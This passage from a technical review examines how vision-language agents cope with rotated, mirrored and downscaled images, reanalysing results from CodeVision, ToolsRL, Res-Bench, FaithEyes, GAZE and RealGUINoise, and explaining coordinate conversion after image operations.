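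Better cropping alone probably doesn't explain the 7B model's 42-point gain on MVToolBench. Its score on V*, which asks about small details in upright photos, rose by only 9.1 points, from 74.6 to 83.7. But without an upright version of MVToolBench, nobody can tell how much of the 42-point gain came from correcting the orientation.

### Which parts of the training matter

Guo and colleagues also trained versions of the 7B model with parts of the method missing. These are their scores:

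| Version | OCRBench, "Rot180" | OCRBench, vertical flip | ChartQAPro, horizontal flip | V* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.2 | 17.0 | 19.5 | 74.6 | 18.1 |
| Worked examples only | 57.0 | 35.8 | 20.9 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| No reward for tools | 60.9 | 61.5 | 28.9 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| No penalties | 68.3 | 66.3 | 24.3 | 71.2 | 55.9 |
| Full method | 72.3 | 67.4 | 30.1 | 83.7 | 60.1 |

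The "Rot180" heading appears to be a mistake. In the paper's main results, 70.2 and 72.3 are the scores for 90-degree rotations, and the scores for 180 degrees are 58.0 and 73.1. (A similar column for ChartQAPro, left out here, has the same problem.) The other three versions appear nowhere else, so their scores could be for either angle. If they are for 90 degrees, the worked examples alone lowered the model's score on sideways text from 70.2 to 57.0. If they are for 180 degrees, the examples made almost no difference, with the score going from 58.0 to 57.0.

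The vertical flip results don't have this ambiguity. Worked examples raised the score from 17.0 to 35.8. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.5 even without the reward for using the right tool, achieving 88% of the full gain. After seeing enough examples, the model could apparently learn to correct flipped text mostly from whether its answers were right. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples made no progress, because the model rarely produced a useful program by chance.

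Removing the penalties barely affected performance on flipped text but lowered the V* score by 12.5 points, to below the untrained model's. The photos in V* are upright, so some of that loss may come from needless turns and flips. Weaker cropping may also have contributed, because this version had no penalty for answering correctly after cropping the wrong area, though such a crop still earned almost no tool reward.

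### Does the gain come from the tool?

Training with CodeVision gives a model a tool and also shows it thousands of rotated and mirrored images. It could learn to read mirrored text directly from that exposure. Comparing the model before and after training can't separate the two effects, but testing the trained model again with its tools disabled would help:

total gain = (trained without tools − untrained) + (trained with tools − trained without tools).

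The first bracket is the gain from what the model learned to do without the tool, and the second is what the tool adds. On vertical flips, the total gain is 67.4 − 17.0 = 50.4 points. Nearly all of that gain would depend on the tool if the trained model scored 20 without tools, but if it scored 60, the model would mostly have learned to read flipped text. Guo and colleagues don't report the trained model's score without tools.

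The result would need careful interpretation, because a model that has learned to call a tool before answering might still write the call, get nothing back, and answer badly for that reason. One remedy is to keep the tool but have it return the image unchanged. Another is to train a second copy of the model on the same images without any tools, so that it has a fair chance to learn to read them.

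Dong and colleagues come closer to this comparison with ToolsRL, a method from April 2026 that uses no worked examples. Their model, again Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chooses from ready-made tools that rotate, flip, zoom, and draw lines or points. It first learns to operate the tools, then to answer questions.

In the first stage, the model gets a rotated or flipped document and has to make it upright, then state which image in its sequence of attempts is the correct one. Its reward is

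R = ½ (max<sub>t</sub> o<sub>t</sub> + o<sub>k</sub>) + R<sub>format</sub>,

where o<sub>t</sub> is 1 if image t is upright and 0 otherwise, and k is the image the model names. Suppose it turns a sideways page the wrong way, producing an upside-down image 1, and then gives that a half turn, producing an upright image 2. It earns the full point for naming image 2 and half a point for naming image 1. Unlike CodeVision's reward, this one doesn't depend on how the page became upright, so an agent loses nothing by trying a turn and looking at the result.

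The second stage rewards only the answer and its format. The model can still use the tools but earns nothing extra for doing so.

The next table compares how ToolsRL and other ways of training the same base model score on the two partly transformed test sets from section 2. Scores are out of 100, with partial credit for near-misses in spelling.

| Training | Documents | Infographics |
|---|---|---|
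| None | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| DeepEyes, which can only zoom | 61.3 | 59.7 |
| Reward for answers only | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| Reward for answers, plus a bonus if a correct answer used any tool | 71.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewards for answers and correct tool use, in one stage | 58.1 | 60.9 |
| ToolsRL | 77.3 | 61.4 |

On documents, ToolsRL gained 27.1 points. The model rewarded only for answers gained 12.4 with about one tool call per question, and DeepEyes gained 11.1 without being able to rotate images, so a large part of the improvement probably doesn't depend on rotation tools. The other 14.7 points came from adding the stage that teaches tool use, which is the best evidence so far that learning to correct an image itself helps. But the comparison isn't clean, because the model rewarded only for answers could have used its one call to rotate the page, and ToolsRL had 200 more training steps.

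The same stage added only 1.4 points on infographics. The training data contained 3,000 transformed documents but no infographics, so the skill may not have carried over to them. Or the infographic questions may be hard for reasons that have little to do with orientation. Scores on upright infographics would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

Models rewarded for both answers and tool use in a single stage did worse on documents than models rewarded for answers alone. Dong and colleagues observed that models trained with both rewards often ignored the tools and reasoned in text instead. CodeVision also combines the two rewards but seems not to have this problem, perhaps because its model has already imitated thousands of tool calls before reinforcement learning begins.

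### Learning to leave upright images alone

Dong and colleagues got better results when they removed upright documents from the first stage. With upright documents included, the model often found that it could name the original image as the correct one without trying anything. Removing them raised the score on transformed documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the average number of tool calls from 7.0 to 4.3. (The final model's 77.3 seems to come from a different run.)

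But this means every document in the first stage needs correcting. An agent trained only on these documents has no reason to check whether a page is already upright. The second stage seems to include upright pages, since about 30% of the documents in the question-answering data were left unaltered. However, it penalises an unnecessary rotation only when the answer is wrong.

The paper's tool-use data suggest that the agent still makes some needless corrections. Rotations and flips made up 5.1% of its tool calls on spatial reasoning tests and 2.3% on charts, although the images were already upright. The agent averaged 3.4 calls per question during training. If it made as many in these tests, it rotated or flipped an image about once in every six spatial questions and once in every thirteen chart questions. Many of these calls may have been harmless, because the agent can return to the original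 image. But the rates are high enough to justify measuring how often it bases its answer on a needlessly altered image.

### Drawing the corrected image

In *ThinkMorph-SSL*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) train BAGEL, a 7-billion-parameter model that can generate images as well as text, to produce the corrected picture without calling a tool. In the first stage of training, the model receives a damaged image with no question or instruction. It describes the image, draws a restored version, and describes the result. This stage uses 270,896 examples, divided roughly equally among seven kinds of damage, so about 39,000 involve rotations and flips. The others include scrambled, noisy, colourless and partly hidden pictures. A second stage teaches the model to draw images that help it answer questions.

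The first stage made the second more effective, adding an average of 6.5 points across three benchmarks of perception and spatial reasoning. None of the twelve benchmarks in the study tests rotated or flipped inputs, and the team always trained on all seven kinds of damage together. The results therefore don't show whether practice with rotation helps a model read a sideways page.

Drawing a turned copy of a receipt is also riskier than using a rotation tool, which only moves the existing pixels, because the drawing may contain a different digit. The study gives some reason to worry about such errors. In one failure, the model drew a panorama of a room that left out a desk and duplicated a sofa, then gave the wrong direction. On a test of spatial reasoning across several photos, 68% of the answers that followed a seriously flawed drawing were wrong, compared with 47% of the others.

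The one published example of rotation and flip recovery would teach a model to mirror a readable page. It shows a website on three devices. In the description of the "corrupted" input, all three screens are in "a normal readable orientation", but the model then proposes to flip the image horizontally. In the description of the "clean" target, the text reads backward.

Either the two pictures are swapped or their descriptions are. One possible cause is how Gu and colleagues make their examples. They take an image from a public collection, transform it, and treat the original as correct. If the original was already mirrored, flipping it makes the text readable, and the supposed repair makes it unreadable again. Without human labels, the method works only to the extent that the source images are the right way round. A single example can't show how common the error is, though the team chose this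 one to represent the task.

### Training a model to tolerate rotation

A model that could read text in any orientation wouldn't need to rotate images first, so it would make fewer tool calls and never spoil an upright image by turning it. The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (January 2026) claims to have made a model completely rotation-invariant with only 24 training examples.

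The thesis begins by testing Gemma-3 4B on nine images at up to six angles. Gemma-3 described an elderly man correctly when his portrait was upright, but called him a proboscis monkey when it was on its side. It described a herder standing in front of horses as a man lying on the ground with a dog reflected above him. Four of the nine images produced errors that the author marked as biased or hallucinated. The author included some images after seeing Gemma-3 fail on them, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often the model fails.

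The extra training was done on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, not on Gemma-3 as section 2 says. The thesis therefore provides no evidence that training corrects Gemma-3's errors.

The training set reportedly had 24 pictures, but it consisted of four images in four orientations each, which makes 16. The other eight must be duplicates or a miscount. Training went through the set three times in effective batches of four, or about 18 small updates to the model. The author then tested the model on rotated versions of the same four images and reported that its descriptions were 100% consistent, with ethnicity and gender always correct.

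A model could pass this test by memorising four descriptions. Showing that it had learned to cope with rotation would require testing it on unseen pictures in several orientations, and the thesis uses none to support its main claim.

The outputs it prints don't fit the claim either. According to the text, the trained model always described one portrait as a young Caucasian man with blue eyes and an olive-green beanie, but the output printed under that portrait's file name describes a bearded man in a yellow hat, mentions a second person, and gives no age, ethnicity or eye colour. At the end of training, the model predicted the next token of its descriptions correctly only about 43% of the time, so it may not even have memorised them.

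The thesis hardly tests built-in tolerance, so none of this counts against it. Dong and colleagues provide better evidence for it, since their model improved considerably on a mostly transformed set of documents, with few tool calls, when only correct answers were rewarded. An agent might also benefit from both abilities, reading most sideways pages directly and turning only those it finds hard. But the two might conflict, because a model with the invariant features described in section 4 couldn't tell which pages need turning.

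A fair comparison would train two copies of one model on the same transformed images for the same number of steps, one with tools and one without, and test both on upright and transformed images. The test should also include transformations that neither copy saw in training. CodeVision and ToolsRL cover six of the eight orientations described in section 1. Neither trains or tests on the other two, which combine a quarter turn with a flip. An agent with tools could correct such an image by applying two operations it already knows, whereas a model trained without tools on the other six would have to read text in an orientation it had never seen in training.

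## Rescaled images, zoom tools and coordinates

Shrinking an image destroys detail, unlike flipping it or rotating it by a quarter turn. If a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has letters 20 pixels tall, shrinking it to 1,000 by 750 pixels leaves them 5 pixels tall. Under the resizing rule in section 1, most Claude models before 4.7 would receive the photo at a similar size, about 1,270 by 950 pixels, with letters about 6 pixels tall.

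A zoom tool can restore detail lost in downscaling only if it opens the original file. It can then crop a region of 1,000 by 750 pixels and pass it on at full size, with letters 20 pixels tall. If only the downscaled copy remains, the same region is about 250 by 188 pixels, and enlarging it four times makes the letters 20 pixels tall again without adding detail. The agent's call looks the same in both cases, so a developer has to know which file the tool reads.

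### How much accuracy falls as images shrink

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, measured the effect of image size alone. They took 1,200 questions from 13 existing benchmarks, all with images more than 1,344 pixels on each side, and dropped questions that two strong models could both answer without the picture. They then shrank every image to 12 sizes, with the longer side running from 1,344 pixels down to 112. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered every question at every size. These are their scores at four of the sizes, in percent:

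| Model | 1,344 pixels | 672 | 336 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 59.9 | 57.5 | 50.4 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.5 | 59.0 | 51.7 | 42.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 47.2 | 36.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 57.3 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.8 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 42.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 40.4 | 39.1 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
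| *Mean* | 55.2 | 53.1 | 48.0 | 38.7 |

Halving the sides lowered scores by about 2 points on average, and shrinking them by a factor of four, as in the example above, lowered scores by about 7.

The effect of image size differs greatly between kinds of question, which these averages don't show. A straight line fitted to the scores on broad questions about a scene rises only from about 72% at the smallest size to 74% at the largest. For reading text, the line rises from about 30% to 76%. That line only approximates the text scores, which stay very low until the letters become clear enough, then climb and level off. So a modest reduction may have no effect on how well a receipt is read, but a slightly larger one may make the total unreadable.

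The paper describes a pervasive lack of stability, but one of its main measures partly creates this impression. It adds up every change in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

ACE = Σ |accuracy at the next size − accuracy at this size|.

ACE counts improvement as error, so a model that improves steadily as the image grows gets a high score. MiniCPM-o-2.6 never got worse with a larger image, and its ACE of 0.222 equals its rise in accuracy from 36.3% to 58.5%. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst ACE of the eight models, 0.299, but 0.237 of that is its overall improvement. Its accuracy fell at only two of the eleven steps, by 3.1 points in total. ACE mostly reflects models making use of extra detail, which is desirable.

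Li and colleagues also tried two ways of enlarging the small images. The first, adding a blank border, makes an image occupy more patches without adding information. It changed accuracy by about 2 points at most, sometimes for the worse, so the loss comes mainly from the missing detail, not from the smaller number of patches. The second was super-resolution, in which another model fills in plausible detail. The next table compares it with the real image at the same size. The baseline scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL, and the recovery shares are calculated from the paper's figures.

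| Enlarged from | To | Small image | After super-resolution | Real image at that size | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 448 | 44.5 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 32% |
| 224 pixels | 896 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 59.8 | 22% |
| 448 pixels | 896 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 39% |

Perfectly correcting a rotated image recovers everything by definition, but the best result here is 39%. Super-resolution can also produce a plausible but wrong digit, the same risk that section 8 describes for models that draw a corrected picture.

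The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on spatial reasoning questions with images of mixed sizes. The model's average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, but its accuracy on text stayed at 54.0%. The training questions weren't about reading, so this doesn't rule out that training could help with text.

### Does the zoomed image cause the better answer?

Guo and colleagues estimate that cropping usually adds only 2% to 5%, but their estimate doesn't establish whether even that gain comes from what the crops show. To find out, in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on five benchmarks of small details in large pictures and interfered with the models in three ways.

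First, they removed the tool and gave the model a prompt that didn't include it. Then they restored the tool but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image. The table gives the average effect of each change across the five benchmarks, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Gain from having the tool | Change when the crops show random places |
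|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Thyme | +4.1 | 0.0 |
| PixelReasoner | +5.0 | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +1.7 | −29.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.7 | −39.1 |
| Mini-o3 | +9.9 | −56.2 |

The mean gain is 4.1 points, in line with that estimate, but individual results vary widely. Of the thirty combinations of model and benchmark, ten gained less than 2 points or lost accuracy, ten gained between 2 and 5, and ten gained more than 5. The largest gain was 21.3 points, for Mini-o3 on the VisualProbe benchmark.

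Thyme scored 4.1 points higher with the tool, but it did just as well when the crops showed the wrong part of the picture, so its gain must have come from something other than seeing the right part. The prompt without tools may have lowered its baseline, as it may have done for PixelReasoner in section 7. Here, though, PixelReasoner lost about as much from wrong crops as it had gained from the tool.

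The large losses of Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models show that their answers depend on their crops, but not that the crops added 30 to 56 points. On V*, Mini-o3 scored 87.8% with proper crops, 82.3% with no tool and 23.6% with random crops, so proper crops added only 5.5 points over having no tool. When a crop didn't match the request, the models often requested another, and 85% of Mini-o3's attempts on V* reached the limit on tool calls. Forcing an answer at the limit recovered some accuracy, but it stayed well below normal.

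### One crop at a time

The third test avoids this chain of repeated requests. Wang and colleagues stopped a model just after a single crop and read off the probability it gave to each answer option. They defined the model's lead as

g = P(correct option) − P(most probable wrong option),

and compared the lead after the real crop with the lead after a random one:

visual evidence gain = g<sub>real</sub> − g<sub>random</sub>.

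Suppose a model's lead is 0.2 before a crop, 0.8 after the real crop and 0.3 after a random one. The real crop raised the lead by 0.6, but 0.1 of that came from making the call, so the content of the real crop added 0.5.

For DeepEyes on V*, the lead grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one. By this measure, 87% of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right place to crop, though the true share may be lower because a large random crop can happen to include the target. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the real crop added 0.200 and the random one added almost nothing. Qwen was already nearly certain before 64% of its calls, and those calls added about zero. On the other calls, when it was less sure, zooming worked well, with an average visual evidence gain of 0.55.

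The team then sorted each model's attempts into four groups: no tool call, calls whose crops had no effect, useful crops followed by poor decisions about when to stop, and effective use. Effective use made up 8% of DeepEyes's attempts on V*, 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45% of Mini-o3's. It contributed 3.3 points of Mini-o3's 5.5-point gain from the tool, and more than Qwen3-VL-8B's entire net gain of 6.9 points.

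Some of that concentration results from how the attempts are sorted. The visual evidence gain is measured towards the correct answer, so an attempt can count as effective only if some crop moved the model towards that answer. If a crop misled the model, its gain is negative, and the attempt can end up among those whose crops had "no effect". It is therefore to be expected that the effective attempts account for most of the improvement. The random-crop results don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that some models gain from having a zoom tool without using what it shows them.

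The audit covers only cropping and only open models. Its method would also suit rotation tools. That would be the test suggested in section 8, which uses a tool that returns the image unchanged.

### Checking the crop before using it

One remedy is to have the agent check each processed image before relying on it. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) runs the same model a second time, under a different prompt, as a checker. The checker receives the question and the new image, but not the main agent's reasoning. It labels the image helpful or unhelpful and gives a reason. The main agent receives helpful images along with the verdict. The software discards unhelpful images and passes on only the reason, so the agent can try another crop or return to the original image.

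The checker also affects training, because the model earns a small reward equal to the share of its tool calls that ran properly and produced a helpful image. The next table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed when the FaithEyes team removed one or both uses of the checker's verdict. The last three columns cover only correct answers for which the model had processed an image. They give the percentage of those answers for which a much larger model judged at least one processed image helpful.

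| Version | Mean accuracy on three detail benchmarks | Helpful image, V* | Helpful image, HR-Bench 4K | Helpful image, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| Main agent doesn't see the verdict | 77.8 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| Reward ignores the verdict | 78.1 | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Neither use | 76.1 | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 |

The checks made helpful crops more than ten times as common on HR-Bench 8K, but average accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. This fits the audit's finding that a model can often answer correctly whatever its crops show. Without either check, the model still beat the untrained Qwen model by 7 points, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the training.

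Checking also reduced token use and tool calls. On HR-Bench 8K, FaithEyes used 14,269 tokens per question, including the checker's, compared with 31,088 for CodeV, an earlier agent. FaithEyes made 0.8 tool calls per question, compared with CodeV's 3.1.

It is less clear whether this would help with a sideways receipt. FaithEyes can write code that rotates an image, but its checker tests whether the relevant object is visible. The total is visible on an upside-down receipt too, so the checker might approve that image. An orientation checker would have to test whether the page is upright, which models judge fairly well. The training reward would also need to change, because an agent that tried two wrong rotations before the right one would receive only a third of the tool reward if the checker rejected the first two.

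### Converting positions back

An agent that clicks a button or draws a box must give a position in the original image. A position it reads off a processed image will be wrong unless the agent converts it, and the conversion depends on the operation. In this table, (u, v) is a position in the processed image, and W and H are the image's width and height before the operation.

| Operation | Position in the image before it |
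|---|---|
| Shrink by a factor of 4 | (4u, 4v) |
| Crop with top-left corner (a, b), enlarged s times | (a + u/s, b + v/s) |
| Quarter turn clockwise | (v, H−1−u) |
| Half turn | (W−1−u, H−1−v) |
| Horizontal flip | (W−1−u, v) |

Suppose software shrinks a screenshot from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750, and a button ends up at (310, 205). The agent then rotates the small image 90 degrees clockwise. The formula from section 1 maps (x, y) to (H−1−y, x), so the button moves to (544, 310). To click it in the original screenshot, the agent has to undo the steps in reverse order. Undoing the rotation gives (310, 750−1−544) = (310, 205), and multiplying by 4 gives (1240, 820).

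If the agent ignores the rotation and only multiplies by 4, it clicks at (2176, 1240). That point is also on the screen, so the agent gets no error and may press a different button. Shrinking the image also magnifies small errors, so a 5-pixel misjudgement in the small image becomes 20 pixels on the real screen. That is enough to move a click from the centre of a 40-pixel-wide button to its edge.

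This problem arises in medicine in *GAZE* (Alim, Alim and Chalcroft, 2026), which lets a model examine brain scans with the simple tools of a radiologist's viewer, then name the disease and draw a box around the abnormality. The model can zoom, crop, rotate and flip the scan, and each of these operations changes the coordinates. The scans are 480 by 480 pixels, so any box drawn on a scan turned by 90 degrees also has valid coordinates in the original. For example, a 90-degree clockwise turn moves an abnormality from (120, 200) to (279, 120), which in the original scan is on the other side of the brain.

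GAZE doesn't convert such boxes. Its prompt tells the model that coordinates from a modified view will score zero unless it resets the image first, and the software gives a warning on the second-to-last turn if the model hasn't done so. The paper gives no count of boxes lost this way. "Reset" was among the three tools that the models called most often, which suggests that they took the instruction seriously. With the viewer tools, Gemini 3 Flash's score for placing boxes rose from 29.5 to 46.8 out of 100, so the extra bookkeeping didn't cancel the benefit. (The lower figure is for several turns of reasoning without tools, and a box needs at least 30% overlap to count.)

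The models received these scans at full size, so zooming could not reveal new pixels. Enlarging a region may still have produced the gain by helping the models use detail already in the image, but the viewer's contrast tools could equally explain it.

A more reliable design would have the software record the operations and convert the agent's final position itself. The conversion formulas are exact for rotations and flips, and the software would apply them every time.

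### When the interface itself rotates

None of these formulas works when a phone switches from portrait to landscape, because the app lays out the screen again instead of turning the picture. The text stays upright, columns widen, buttons move, and some controls may slide out of view. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, a button at (540, 1800) would move to (119, 540) if the picture had simply turned clockwise, but in the new layout it could be anywhere. The agent has to take a new screenshot and find the button again. A rotation tool would only turn the already upright text on its side.

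For *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 42 disturbances into websites and Android apps. On phones, "Orientation Flip" switches an app from portrait to landscape, and "Font Scale" makes its text and controls smaller. The other phone conditions are overlays, full-screen promotions, incoming calls, notifications and the keyboard. Agents had up to ten steps and three attempts for each task, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

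Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, both running on GPT-5.5, each completed 14 of the 35 phone tasks (40.0%) without disturbances. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed 9 (25.7%) and AppAgent completed 3 (8.6%). Under the visual disturbances, which include the orientation and font conditions, overlays and promotions, Mobile-Agent-E lost 12.5% of its successes and AppAgent lost 62.5%.

These figures can't be attributed to rotation or small text, because a promotion that covers the whole screen is a very different obstacle. Separate success rates for rotation and small text would not be very informative either. The 35 tasks come from five apps, with seven tasks each, and are spread over seven conditions, so each condition probably has only five tasks. At that size, one more failure would lower a success rate by 20 percentage points.

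To choose where to tap, AppAgent picks from a list of labelled elements, whereas Mobile-Agent-E gives coordinates. AppAgent coped much worse with new layouts, although one might expect the list to help, since a button keeps its identity when it moves. The agents differ in many other ways, and Wu and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory.

A phone can redraw small text on a live screen in full detail at a larger size, which isn't possible with small text in a photo. The agent has to raise the font size or zoom within the app to get this detail, because enlarging a screenshot only stretches its existing pixels.
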